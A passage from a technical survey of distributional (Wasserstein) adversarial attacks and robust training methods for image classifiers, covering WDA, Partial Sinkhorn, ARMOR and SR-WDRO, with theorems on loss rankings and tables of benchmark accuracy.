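The interaction is also weak. Zheng and colleagues choose $h$ so that two images at the median distance have a similarity of $1/M$. With their MNIST settings of $c=1.1$ and $M=200$, if all the other images were at that distance from a given image, their gradients together would have about half a percent of the weight of the image's own gradient. The method then takes the sign of the result, so the interaction can matter only for pixels where the image's own gradient is close to zero or where other images have much larger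 gradients. A second version of the method passes only positions between images, not gradients, and performs almost as well.

The attack was clearly more effective than PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only slightly more effective on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of adversarially trained models, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Runs of the attack | PGD | Distributionally Adversarial Attack |
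|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | about 92.5% | about 90.5% |
| MNIST | 50 random starts | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 71.5% | 67.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 random starts | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 45.09% | 44.98% |

In 2018 these results put the method at the top of the leaderboards that Mądry's group kept for its MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The CIFAR-10 gain was 11 test images in 10,000. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 images are too complex and too sparsely spread for a batch of test images to represent their distribution.

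Each image keeps its own limit, so the best possible attack on it does not depend on any other image. Interaction between images can only help the search get closer to that best attack. The results with random restarts, which also improve the search, support this reading. Restarts reduce the method's lead over PGD from about 2 points to 0.7 on MNIST and from 3.9 to 2.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

### A learned transport map

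Every attack so far must compute gradients for each image it perturbs. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* instead trains a neural network $T$ that takes an input and returns its perturbed version. The network is a flow model, which moves inputs gradually along continuous, reversible paths. Training adjusts $T$ to raise the average of

$$L(T(x))-\frac1{2\gamma}\lVert T(x)-x\rVert_2^2 ,$$

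where $\gamma$ is fixed in advance. This is WRM's penalised loss with $\lambda=1/(2\gamma)$, so the user again sets a price and has to measure the resulting budget.

The motivation is that the worst-case distribution for a finite sample is a set of isolated points, so an attacker who knows where each training image should go still doesn't know what to do with a new one. The paper illustrates this with samples from two overlapping bell curves. The usual discrete solution only moves weight among the training points, but the learned map also applies to new test points.

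Inputs share information here through the parameters of $T$. An update made for one image changes how the map treats every other image, especially similar ones. The parameters can potentially carry much more information than a single number, and they can affect direction as well as distance. With unlimited flexibility, however, the best $T$ would need no shared information, because it would send each input to the peak of its own penalised loss, which is what WRM looks for one image at a time. The inputs influence one another only because a real network has limited capacity and must treat similar inputs alike.

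On images already in hand, a learned map therefore cannot do better than an exact search for each image under the same penalty. It could beat PGD by dividing the budget unequally across images, as any penalised attack does, or by avoiding poor local maxima where gradient ascent from a single image gets stuck. The paper's advantage over WRM at attack budgets above 0.2 is consistent with the second explanation, since WRM's search has many local maxima when the penalty is small. A more certain, practical benefit is that the trained map can perturb a new input in one pass, without a gradient of the classifier.

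## Choosing how much probability to move, and which loss to maximise

W-PGD searches for adversarial examples and divides the budget between them at the same time. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps. Its Wasserstein distributional attacks (WDA) first search for misclassified versions of each image separately, then solve one linear program that allocates the shared budget across the images to cause the most errors. WDA lowers accuracy much further than W-PGD does. Le and colleagues also prove two theorems about the losses that distributional methods maximise, and both are unfavourable to cross-entropy.

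### Collecting candidate points

For each image, WDA needs a list of candidates that an attacker may move it to. The list always includes the original image, so the attacker can leave the image unchanged. Any attack can supply the other candidates, and Le and colleagues add their own search.

Their search starts from a correctly classified image and heads for one wrong class at a time. On CIFAR-10 it tries the three wrong classes with the highest logits (five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet). For wrong class $j$ and $\ell_\infty$ distance, each step is

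$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x(z_j-z_y)\big),$$

the direction in which $z_j$ gains fastest on the correct logit $z_y$. The step size is $\epsilon/4$ and there are at most 16 steps, so the search can go as far as $4\epsilon$ from the original image, or 32 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

Once the model makes an error, the search starts bisecting. Suppose the model was right when the image had moved 10 levels and wrong at 12. The search tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the switch from right to wrong, and repeats. Eight halvings narrow the two-level gap to less than a hundredth of a level. The search then keeps the nearest error it found for any of the wrong classes.

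A pointwise attacker doesn't need this precision, but under a shared budget with $p=2$, moving an image 8 levels when 4 would have been enough uses four times as much of the budget. When the candidates come from another attack, Le and colleagues therefore also search by bisection along the straight line from the original image to each adversarial example.

PGD and W-PGD clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, but the published pseudocode for the search does not. If the code also omits this step, some of the search's advantage comes from images with pixel values outside that range, which an image file could not store.

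### Spending the budget with a linear program

Let $Z_i$ be the list for image $i$, and let $w_{i,z}$ be the probability that the attacker moves from image $i$ to candidate $z$. For equally weighted images, the second stage solves

$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}=\frac1n\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}\,d(x_i,z)^p\le\epsilon^p .$$

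Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss at the candidate and $d(x_i,z)$ is its distance from the original. Only the last constraint connects the images. If $\ell$ counts errors, only the nearest misclassified candidate on each image's list matters, and the program becomes the fractional knapsack problem of Ho-Nguyen and Wright.

For example, take two images, $\epsilon=1$ and $p=2$, so the squared distances may total at most 2. Suppose the model misclassifies image A once it has moved by 0.7, and image B once it has moved by 1.2. If W-PGD moves A by 1.2 and B by 0.74, it uses 1.99 of the budget and causes one error. If the lists contain the nearest error for each image, the linear program uses 0.49 for A and 1.44 for B, a total of 1.93, and the model gets both wrong. The program cannot find B's error by itself, so some search must first have moved B further than W-PGD did.

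The dual variable $\lambda$ is present here too. By the duality of linear programs, the maximum equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z\in Z_i}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(x_i,z)^p\big]\Big\},$$

which is the usual dual with a short list in place of the search over all possible images. Unlike UDR, WDA optimises $\lambda$ exactly for those lists, using the current model and the whole test set.

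The attacker searches for each image's adversarial example independently of the other images. When the loss is the error count, $\lambda$ determines only whether the attacker uses that example or leaves the image unchanged.

Splitting an image's probability has little effect on accuracy here. Gao and Kleywegt showed that an optimal solution needs to split only one image, so forbidding the split would change accuracy on 10,000 test images by at most 0.01 percentage points. The gain over W-PGD must therefore come from choosing better destinations and choosing which images to move.

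### Accuracy under WDA

Le and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 models, four CIFAR-100 models and four ImageNet models, all from RobustBench. They used $\ell_\infty$ distance, with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet, and ran each attack at $p=1$, $p=2$ and $p=\infty$. They evaluated the attacks on all 10,000 test images of each CIFAR dataset and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

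The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 84.59% clean accuracy. In each of the first six rows, a different attack supplies the candidates, and the linear program then allocates the budget. The minimum-margin attack tries to reduce the correct logit's lead over the other logits. APGD is the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Source of candidates | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ | Minutes |
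|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues' search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% | 4 |
| W-PGD | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% | 5 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% | 2 |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% | 104 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 19.97% | 36.42% | 58.39% | 5 |
| APGD, DLR | 24.80% | 40.59% | 57.58% | 5 |
| W-PGD without the linear program | | 46.71% | | 5 |

At $p=2$, W-PGD on its own leaves accuracy at 46.71%. Giving its candidates to the linear program reduces this to 31.42%, and the new search reduces it to 25.19%. All three figures are upper bounds on the true accuracy, because a better search could find nearer errors.

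Reallocation explains only part of the drop from 46.71% to 31.42%. WDA also used W-PGD's outputs at a budget of $4\epsilon$ and the bisected points, whereas the direct attack used only the outputs at $\epsilon$. In a separate test, adding the bisected points lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at $p=1$ and $p=2$, depending on the attack and dataset. Much of the benefit therefore comes from not overshooting the decision boundary.

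AutoAttack's component attacks all search for errors one image at a time. Applying the linear program to their candidates lowers accuracy to 34.96%, almost 12 points below W-PGD used directly. On this model, comparing the images once, at the end, lowered accuracy more than pooling gradient information at every step, as W-PGD does.

At $p=\infty$ there is no budget to share across the sample, and wherever Le and colleagues report results with and without the linear program, it gains at most 0.06 points. At $p=2$, it gained between 6 and 15 points over direct W-PGD on the three ResNet-18 models they compared. Sharing a budget matters greatly for distributional attacks but hardly at all for pointwise ones, which fits the small gains that Bui and colleagues measured with pointwise tests.

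The pattern extends to the larger models. These are average accuracies at $p=2$:

| Dataset | W-PGD directly | Linear program, W-PGD's candidates | Linear program, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.56% | 33.63% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.24% | 14.21% | 9.08% |
| ImageNet | 35.10% | 25.06% | 17.71% |

The new search gave the lowest accuracy on every model at $p=2$, apart from a tie at zero on a non-robust network. At $p=1$ it was not always best. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, W-PGD's candidates reduced accuracy to 0.00%, while the new search reduced it to 2.03%. The most likely reason is that the new search found no misclassified candidates for some images within 16 steps, so the linear program had none to move those images' probability to.

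Bartoldson and colleagues' model, the RobustBench leader, has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack's pointwise test. WDA lowers this to 42.57% at $p=2$ and 28.53% at $p=1$, with the same $\epsilon$ of 8/255.

Rankings can also change, but one of these changes depends on which search supplies the candidates. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 scores 65.84% and a WideResNet-70-16 scores 70.84% under the pointwise minimum-margin attack. At $p=2$ the new search puts the smaller network ahead, by 40.76% to 38.32%. But the same search, used as a pointwise attack, misses 6.3 points of the smaller network's known errors and only 2.5 points of the larger one's. With W-PGD's candidates, the larger network leads again, by 42.80% to 41.55%. The linear program could also take the candidates from every attack together, which could only tighten the estimate. Le and colleagues kept the attacks separate to compare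 them.

None of the 18 models was trained with UDR, so the distributional robustness of UDR models remains unmeasured. The test would take only minutes on small networks.

### Only the error count always ranks models correctly

The linear program needs no gradients, unlike a search through pixel space, so it can use the error count. WDA therefore uses logit differences to find errors and then counts the errors to divide the budget. WRM and UDR use a surrogate loss for the whole problem, and the two theorems apply in that setting.

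Le and colleagues ask which losses always rank models in the same order as their worst-case error rates. Their first theorem says that, for any $p$ from 1 to infinity, a loss does this for every finite sample, every positive budget and every pair of models only if it has the form

$$\ell(y,s)=b_y+a\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the scores } s \text{ give an error}\},\qquad a>0 .$$

The loss must be a rescaled error count, plus a constant $b_y$ that may depend on the label. The attacker cannot change labels, so the mix of cats and dogs is the same for both models. The constant therefore adds the same amount to each model's loss and doesn't affect the comparison between them.

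The scale $a$ cannot depend on the label, because a model with more errors could then have a lower loss. Suppose the sample is 60% cats and 40% dogs, and an error adds a loss of 1 on a cat and 3 on a dog. A model that misclassifies every cat and no dogs has a 60% error rate and an average loss of 0.6, while a model that misclassifies every dog and no cats has a 40% error rate and an average loss of 1.2.

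The loss must also treat mild and severe errors the same. Suppose a mild error adds 1 to the loss and a severe one adds 5. A model with mild errors on 60% of the sample then has an average loss of 0.6, while a model with severe errors on 40% has an average loss of 2, so the less accurate model has the lower loss. The same problem arises if the loss rewards confidence in correct predictions, because high confidence on the rest of the sample can then offset many errors. Le and colleagues' proof constructs counterexamples of these kinds for every loss outside the permitted form. Cross-entropy, DLR and the hinge loss all vary among correct predictions, so none of them has the permitted form.

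### How cross-entropy can prefer the less robust model

The second theorem shows that when a loss ranks two models wrongly, the mistake can be almost as large as possible. For cross-entropy and many similar losses, and for any positive budget, there are a sample and two models such that the first makes no errors under attack and the second has a worst-case error rate as close to 100% as one likes, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss.

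A small example has two classes, a single data point, $p=2$ and $\epsilon=1$. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at inputs less than 1.054 from the data point and 0.49 at all other inputs. Model B gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 everywhere. Without an attack, both models classify the data point correctly.

The attacker can move 90% of the data point's weight a distance of 1.054, since $0.9\times1.054^2\approx1$. Model A is wrong on all of the moved weight, but no movement causes an error in model B.

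| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy under attack | 10% | 100% |
| Worst-case cross-entropy | $0.9\times0.713+0.1\times0.010=0.643$ | 0.673 |

Anyone choosing by worst-case cross-entropy would pick model A. Its errors are by small margins, so their loss is only slightly higher than that of model B's low-confidence correct answers, and its confident correct answers on the remaining 10% bring its average loss below model B's.

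With two classes, the example works only if both models are close to undecided, but with ten it works for a much wider range of predictions. A model that gives the correct class 0.30 and each of the other nine about 0.08 is right, with a cross-entropy of 1.20. A model that gives the correct class 0.45 and another class 0.50 is wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.80. If each model always predicted this way, the second would have the lower loss but would never be right.

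Maximising cross-entropy can also make an attack on a single model fail. Suppose one perturbation of an image produces the first set of probabilities above and another produces the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first and causes no error. Le and colleagues cite a proof by Robey and colleagues that this can happen even when the attacker finds the exact maximum.

The theorem covers any loss with two properties. Some correct prediction must have a loss below that of every error, and the losses of correct predictions must reach, or come arbitrarily close to, the lowest loss an error can have. Le and colleagues check these properties for cross-entropy, DLR and the logistic, exponential and hinge losses. Bai and colleagues' ReDLR has them too, because it is zero for every error and just below zero for a barely correct prediction. ReDLR stops the attacker from wasting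 budget on existing errors, but it still doesn't rank models reliably.

Large reversals require a high loss. WRM's certificate is still valid, because the worst-case error rate is at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. For model A this limit is 93%, close to its actual 90%. Once the worst-case cross-entropy reaches 0.693, the limit is at least 100% and no longer constrains the error rate.

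Ranking every pair of models is also a stricter standard than statisticians usually apply. They call a loss consistent if driving it to its minimum over all possible models also drives the error rate to its minimum. Under pointwise attacks, a loss can fail even this standard. According to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024), under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the most robust possible classifier is unique in a certain sense.

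### The CIFAR-10 illustration

The models in the proofs are arbitrary functions, so Le and colleagues looked for the same reversals among trained networks. They compared the ResNet-18 from the first table with eight other CIFAR-10 models. They ran the linear program twice for each model on the same candidates, once to maximise errors and once to maximise cross-entropy.

The paper's example from the full test set is a model that was more accurate than the ResNet-18 under attack but had a higher cross-entropy, at all three values of $p$. This is weaker evidence than one might expect from the theorem, because the candidates came from the new search, which stops just past the decision boundary. An attacker who wanted a high cross-entropy would push images much further into the wrong class. Accuracy and cross-entropy rank the two models differently on these candidates, but the exact worst-case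 losses might be ordered differently.

Le and colleagues also found the extreme reversal for each of the eight pairs, on samples of a single hand-picked image. In each case, the model with the lower cross-entropy misclassified the image and the other model classified every candidate correctly. The original image had the highest cross-entropy on both models' lists, so the cross-entropy attack did not move it. Real networks can therefore produce the reversal, but these cases don't show how often it would affect a choice between models on thousands of images.

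### What the theorems mean for WRM and UDR

WRM and UDR-PGD both search for adversarial examples by maximising cross-entropy. Even with a perfect search and the optimal $\lambda$, either method would find the attack that raises cross-entropy most, which may not be the attack that causes the most errors. Training would then favour the model with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy, even if another model is more robust. Solving the dual more accurately therefore does not guarantee higher robust accuracy.

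Both theorems also hold at $p=\infty$, and PGD training also uses cross-entropy, so this is not a reason to prefer pointwise training. But cross-entropy harms an attack more when the attack shares its budget across the sample, as W-PGD's results with different losses showed. UDR largely avoided this problem on CIFAR-10, but only because it gave nearly every image the same limit.

UDR-TRADES and UDR-MART maximise a KL divergence that also depends on the clean prediction, so the theorems don't cover them as stated. The divergence also doesn't count errors, since it is zero whenever a model makes the same wrong prediction before and after the attack.

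Researchers can still use the error count for decisions that need no gradient, such as choosing $\lambda$ for WRM or the temperature $\tau$ for UDR, or deciding when to stop training.

### Partial Sinkhorn

*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) addresses the waste differently, by keeping cross-entropy and adding a penalty. It limits the average movement over the sample with $p=1$, measuring each image's movement by the sum of its absolute pixel changes. The paper first tests an attack without the penalty, on 1,000 points in the plane with a linear classifier. The attack pushed points that were already misclassified to extreme positions and focused less on those that were still classified correctly.

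To add their penalty, they describe the change to an image as a movement of brightness between its pixels. For each image, a matrix $P$ records how much brightness goes from pixel $j$ to pixel $k$. Each unit that moves counts as 2, because one pixel loses it and another gains it, and brightness that stays in place counts as 0. If the total brightness stays the same, the smallest possible count over all such matrices equals the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

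This borrows from *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, a 2019 attack that uses Wasserstein distance differently, to measure the movement of brightness within a single image. That measure suits small shifts and rotations. Bertolace and colleagues use the matrices inside each image but share one budget across the whole sample.

Their penalty is the negative entropy $\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\log P_{jk}$, which is lower when brightness is spread over many routes. The algorithm, Partial Sinkhorn, replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation at the current images. The best matrix then has a formula:

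$$P_{jk}=x_j\,\frac{e^{\tau g_k-\gamma C_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{\tau g_l-\gamma C_{jl}}} .$$

Here $x_j$ is the original brightness of pixel $j$, $g_k$ is the loss gradient at pixel $k$, and $C_{jk}$ is 0 if $j=k$ and 2 otherwise. $\tau$ is the inverse of the penalty's weight and is unrelated to UDR's temperature. The multiplier $\gamma$, which corresponds to $\lambda$ in the dual, is the same for every image, and the algorithm adjusts it until the whole sample meets the budget. The algorithm then adds up the brightness arriving at each pixel, recomputes the gradients and repeats.

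In an image with two pixels of brightness 0.6 and 0.4, gradients 0 and 1, and $\tau=\gamma=1$, 26.9% of the first pixel's brightness moves to the second and 4.7% of the second's moves to the first, so the new values are about 0.458 and 0.542. If images with steeper gradients joined the sample and raised $\gamma$ to 2, only 4.7% of the first pixel's brightness would move. The entropy penalty also wastes some of the budget. At $\gamma=1$ the pixels change by a total of 0.285, but 0.361 counts against the budget, because it includes brightness that crosses in opposite directions and cancels out.

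In the two-dimensional test, the penalised attack moved points near the boundary just across it and no longer sent others to extremes. The penalty works only indirectly, though, because it discourages concentrated movement in every image, whether or not the model already misclassifies it. ReDLR and the error count in WDA remove the incentive to attack existing errors.

Bertolace and colleagues also attacked linear classifiers on MNIST that separated 0s from 1s or 3s from 8s. For the same average absolute change, Partial Sinkhorn lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, most clearly when the changes were small. With large changes, the two performed about equally. Partial Sinkhorn took an average of 7 outer rounds and 56 inner iterations. Its convergence proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the input, which is true for these linear classifiers but not for deep networks in general.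 Even then, the proof guarantees only that the method converges to a stationary point.

The measure favoured Partial Sinkhorn. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient when the measure is the sum of all the changes. An attack that changed only the most influential pixels would probably have beaten FGSM on this measure, even with a separate, equal budget for each image. Bertolace and colleagues tested neither such an attack nor W-PGD, so it is unclear how much of Partial Sinkhorn's advantage came from sharing the budget.

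## Combining movement with reweighting of hard examples

In every attack described so far, each input has weight $1/n$ in the average loss, even if the attacker moves it or splits it between two destinations. Some methods also let the attacker change these weights, so that inputs with high losses count for more.

Reweighting alone cannot create adversarial examples, because it only shifts weight among existing images. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* that researchers long treated reweighting separately from Wasserstein distance, using measures such as the KL divergence. Their framework combines the two by giving each data point a weight as a second coordinate. The attacker can change this weight too, and the change counts toward the attack budget.

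### One budget for moving and reweighting

In *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Ebrahimi develop a closely related framework and use it to train image classifiers. The attacker first changes the weight of image $i$ from $1/n$ to $p_i$, then moves the image to $x_i'$, and pays for both steps from one budget:

$$\max_{p,\,x'}\;\sum_i p_i\,L(\theta,x_i',y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i p_i\log(np_i)+\sum_i p_i\,c(x_i,x_i')\le\epsilon .$$

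The first sum in the constraint is the KL divergence of the new weights from equal weights. It is zero if the weights stay equal and rises to $\log n$ if one image has all the weight. The second sum is the transport cost.

As in the plain Wasserstein dual, attach a price $\lambda$ to the budget. The attacker then maximises

$$\lambda\epsilon+\sum_i p_i\big[L(\theta,x_i',y_i)-\lambda c(x_i,x_i')\big]-\lambda\sum_i p_i\log(np_i).$$

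Whatever the weights are, the best destination for image $i$ is the one that maximises its own bracket. This is the same search as before, and its value is again $\phi_\lambda(i)$. The attacker still has to choose weights that add up to 1. At the best choice, the derivative with respect to every $p_i$ has the same value $\mu$:

$$\phi_\lambda(i)-\lambda\log(np_i)-\lambda=\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\phi_\lambda(i)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_\lambda(j)/\lambda}} .$$

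Putting these weights back into the objective gives the dual:

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\;\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\phi_\lambda(i)/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

This dual replaces the plain dual's average of the $\phi_\lambda(i)$ with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Its minimum equals the attacker's true maximum because the expected loss is linear in the attacked distribution and the combined cost is convex in it.

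### Weights for three inputs

Suppose three inputs have penalised losses $\phi_\lambda$ of 1, 2 and 3, and $\lambda=1$. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which add up to 30.19. Dividing each one by this total gives the weights in the third column.

| Penalised loss | Plain average | KL divergence | $\alpha$-divergence, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
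| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The log-average is 2.31, compared with a plain average of 2. If the third input's penalised loss fell to 2, the first input's weight would rise from 0.09 to 0.16, even though nothing about that input had changed.

In UDR, every image has the same weight, and a batch affects only later images, through $\lambda$. With reweighting, an image's weight depends on the losses of the other images in its batch. The parameter update uses the weighted gradient $\sum_i p_i\nabla_\theta L$, so in the KL column the third input's gradient has over seven times the weight of the first's.

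The other images still affect $p_i$ only through the sum in the denominator and the shared $\lambda$. At a given $\lambda$, reweighting changes how much each adversarial example influences training, but not the example itself. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) links the examples more closely by reassigning destinations between images when separate searches have wasted movement.

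In the KL formula, $\lambda$ sets both the penalty on movement and how sharply the weights increase with the penalised loss. If the penalised losses stayed at 1, 2 and 3, the weights would be 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 at $\lambda=10$, but at $\lambda=0.1$ the third input would get nearly all the weight. Birrell and Ebrahimi multiply the transport cost by a constant, which they tune to adjust the two effects separately. A very large constant penalises movement so heavily that only reweighting remains, while a very small one, with the budget scaled down to match, leaves only movement.

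The last column of the table uses a different measure of reweighting, an $\alpha$-divergence. At $\alpha=2$ the weights are

$$p_i=\frac1n\max\Big(0,\frac{\phi_\lambda(i)-\rho}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where the threshold $\rho$ makes them add up to 1. In the example $\rho=1$, so the easiest input has no weight at all. Training ignores such an input until its penalised loss rises above the threshold, which changes as the model does.

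### Results on MNIST and CIFAR

Birrell and Ebrahimi call their training methods ARMOR. They added reweighting to UDR-PGD, TRADES and MART, then tested the models under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, following Bui and colleagues' settings.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR-PGD | 81.7% | 48.4% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
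| UDR-PGD, reweighted | 80.3% | 48.6% | 70.5% | 43.8% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 46.7% |
| UDR-TRADES | 84.4% | 49.9% | 69.6% | 47.8% |
| TRADES, reweighted | 80.8% | 51.8% | 67.1% | 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% | 48.2% | 68.1% | 44.8% |
| UDR-MART | 80.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% | 48.5% |
| MART, reweighted | 81.0% | 50.6% | 65.5% | 50.2% |

The abstract's figures of 1.9 and 2.1 points are the gains of reweighted TRADES over UDR-TRADES. But the reweighted versions of TRADES and MART don't use UDR's soft movement cost. Their cost is zero inside the $\epsilon$-ball and infinite outside it, so reweighting uses the entire shared budget. In effect, they make ordinary pointwise adversarial examples and weight them unequally. Reweighting adds 2.7 points to plain TRADES and 2.4 to plain MART on CIFAR-10, and 3.2 and 5.4 points on CIFAR-100.

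Only the reweighted UDR-PGD model combines reweighting with a soft movement cost. On CIFAR-10, it gains 0.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains 1.9 and loses 3.0. These results support reweighting more than they support combining it with a shared movement budget.

The gains from reweighting are uncertain. When Birrell and Ebrahimi reran UDR-PGD on CIFAR-10 with Bui and colleagues' code, they got 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the original paper reported 44.8%. This 3.6-point gap is larger than any gain from reweighting on CIFAR-10. They also copied the TRADES and MART results from the original paper instead of retraining those baselines, so differences in set-up could account for part of the improvement.

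On MNIST, PGD training scored 97.1% under a PGD attack, and the best reweighted model, which also trained on clean images, scored 98.1%. Without clean images, the best reweighted result was 97.7%. Birrell and Ebrahimi also examined the 225 test digits that at least one of three models (FGSM training, PGD training and an ARMOR model) got right and at least one got wrong. ARMOR got 88% of these right and PGD training 44%, a difference of only 98 digits out of 10,000.

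### Statistical guarantees

A model trained against the worst case for its training sample may do worse against the worst case for the whole population. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound this difference. Let $V_n$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any allowed model achieves on the sample, and $V$ the same quantity for the population. If losses lie between 0 and $\beta$ and change at a limited rate as the input moves, then for transport without reweighting

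$$\Pr\big(V-V_n\ge 2D_n+t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2/\beta^2},$$

and the same bound holds for $V_n-V$. Here $D_n$ measures the complexity of the set of models and shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, under suitable conditions. With $\beta=1$, 50,000 images and $t=0.01$, the probability is below one in 20,000.

Earlier bounds of this kind covered only Wasserstein distances. Birrell and Shen's bounds also cover UDR-style soft penalties for leaving a ball. A second theorem adds reweighting, but only for classification. Its bound has an extra term for each class, which is small only if the class is common enough for the sample size.

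For a deep network, $D_n$ may be far larger than 0.01, and the guarantee would then be of little practical use. The theorems also concern the exact worst case, which gradient ascent may not find.

### Smoothing the search around each image

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, use the same log-average of exponentials for a different purpose. They start from the pointwise attack and replace the highest loss in the ball around each image with

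$$s\,\log\;\mathbb E_{u}\big[e^{L(\theta,u,y_i)/s}\big],$$

where $u$ is a random point in $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ and $s$ controls the smoothing. Suppose a ball held just three equally likely points, with losses 1, 2 and 3. The pointwise attacker would choose the third and get 3. The smoothed value is 2.31 at $s=1$ and 2.89 at $s=0.1$. The weights at $s=1$ are again 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, but they now belong to three versions of one image.

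The training objective is the unweighted average of these smoothed values. Because the logarithm is inside that average, no image's loss affects another's weight. The method smooths the uneven loss surface that PGD searches. Training needs only the losses at random points in each ball, without gradient ascent on pixels.

Wang and colleagues show what the method penalises when both $\epsilon$ and $s$ are small. If $s$ shrinks much faster than $\epsilon$, it penalises the size of the input gradient, as the unsmoothed attack does. If $\epsilon$ shrinks much faster than $s$, it penalises how much the loss varies in random directions, which can be a much weaker penalty. In a Euclidean ball with MNIST's 784 dimensions, a random point typically changes a linear loss by only about 1/28 of the greatest possible change, and the best of 128 random points changes it by about a tenth.

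For the image experiments, they set $\epsilon=0.45$ and $s=0.9$ and sampled up to 128 points per ball. On MNIST and two similar datasets, the smoothed method had lower error than a one-step gradient method and its iterated version, especially under large perturbations. They attribute this to the gradient methods' linear approximations, which are poor for large perturbations. They largely followed Sinha and colleagues' set-up but did not compare the smoothed method with WRM. On the pole-balancing task with the pole's mass doubled, the robust controller scored 394 on average and an ordinary one scored 188. They did not compare it with another adversarial method there either.

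### Robust overfitting

With both PGD training and UDR, robust test accuracy falls late in training even as accuracy on the training attacks keeps rising, a problem known as robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to statistical error, the difference between a finite training set and the population, which a movement budget alone does not account for.

Their method, SR-WDRO, gives the attacker two separate budgets. The attacker may first move the sample by up to $\epsilon$ in Wasserstein distance and then reweight it within a KL budget $\gamma$. They measure the divergence in the opposite direction from Birrell and Ebrahimi:

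$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{1}{np_i}\le\gamma .$$

The left side grows without limit as any weight approaches zero, so every image keeps a positive weight. The weights are proportional to $1/(a-L_i)$, where $L_i$ is the loss on adversarial example $i$ and $a$ is a number above the highest loss, chosen so that the weights use exactly the budget. With losses of 1, 2 and 3 and the default $\gamma=0.1$, the weights are about 0.18, 0.28 and 0.54.

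In practice, the algorithm makes adversarial examples and updates $\lambda$ as UDR does, then solves for the weights within the batch. Training takes less than 1% longer than with UDR.

Liu and colleagues prove that the training objective is an upper bound on the population loss with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the space of possible inputs. For CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, $p=1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distance, $\delta$ is at most $4/255$. Since $\gamma n=5{,}000$, the bound says something only if $m$ is below about 900. Nine hundred images cannot come within four brightness levels, at every pixel, of all possible photographs. Liu and colleagues reply that natural images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26, but even a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 would need about $10^{39}$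 such balls. The theorem therefore can't explain the method's results on this dataset.

They also tested HR, an earlier method that in effect applies the same kind of reweighting to PGD examples. Comparing the four methods shows the effect of reweighting with and without UDR. Each table cell gives peak and final accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | PGD, reweighted (HR) | UDR | UDR, reweighted (SR-WDRO) |
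|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52.91% → 45.16% | 51.23% → 47.32% | 53.23% → 46.60% | 51.95% → 48.58% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 55.64% → 48.81% | 52.45% → 48.45% | 55.82% → 49.01% | 53.87% → 51.26% |
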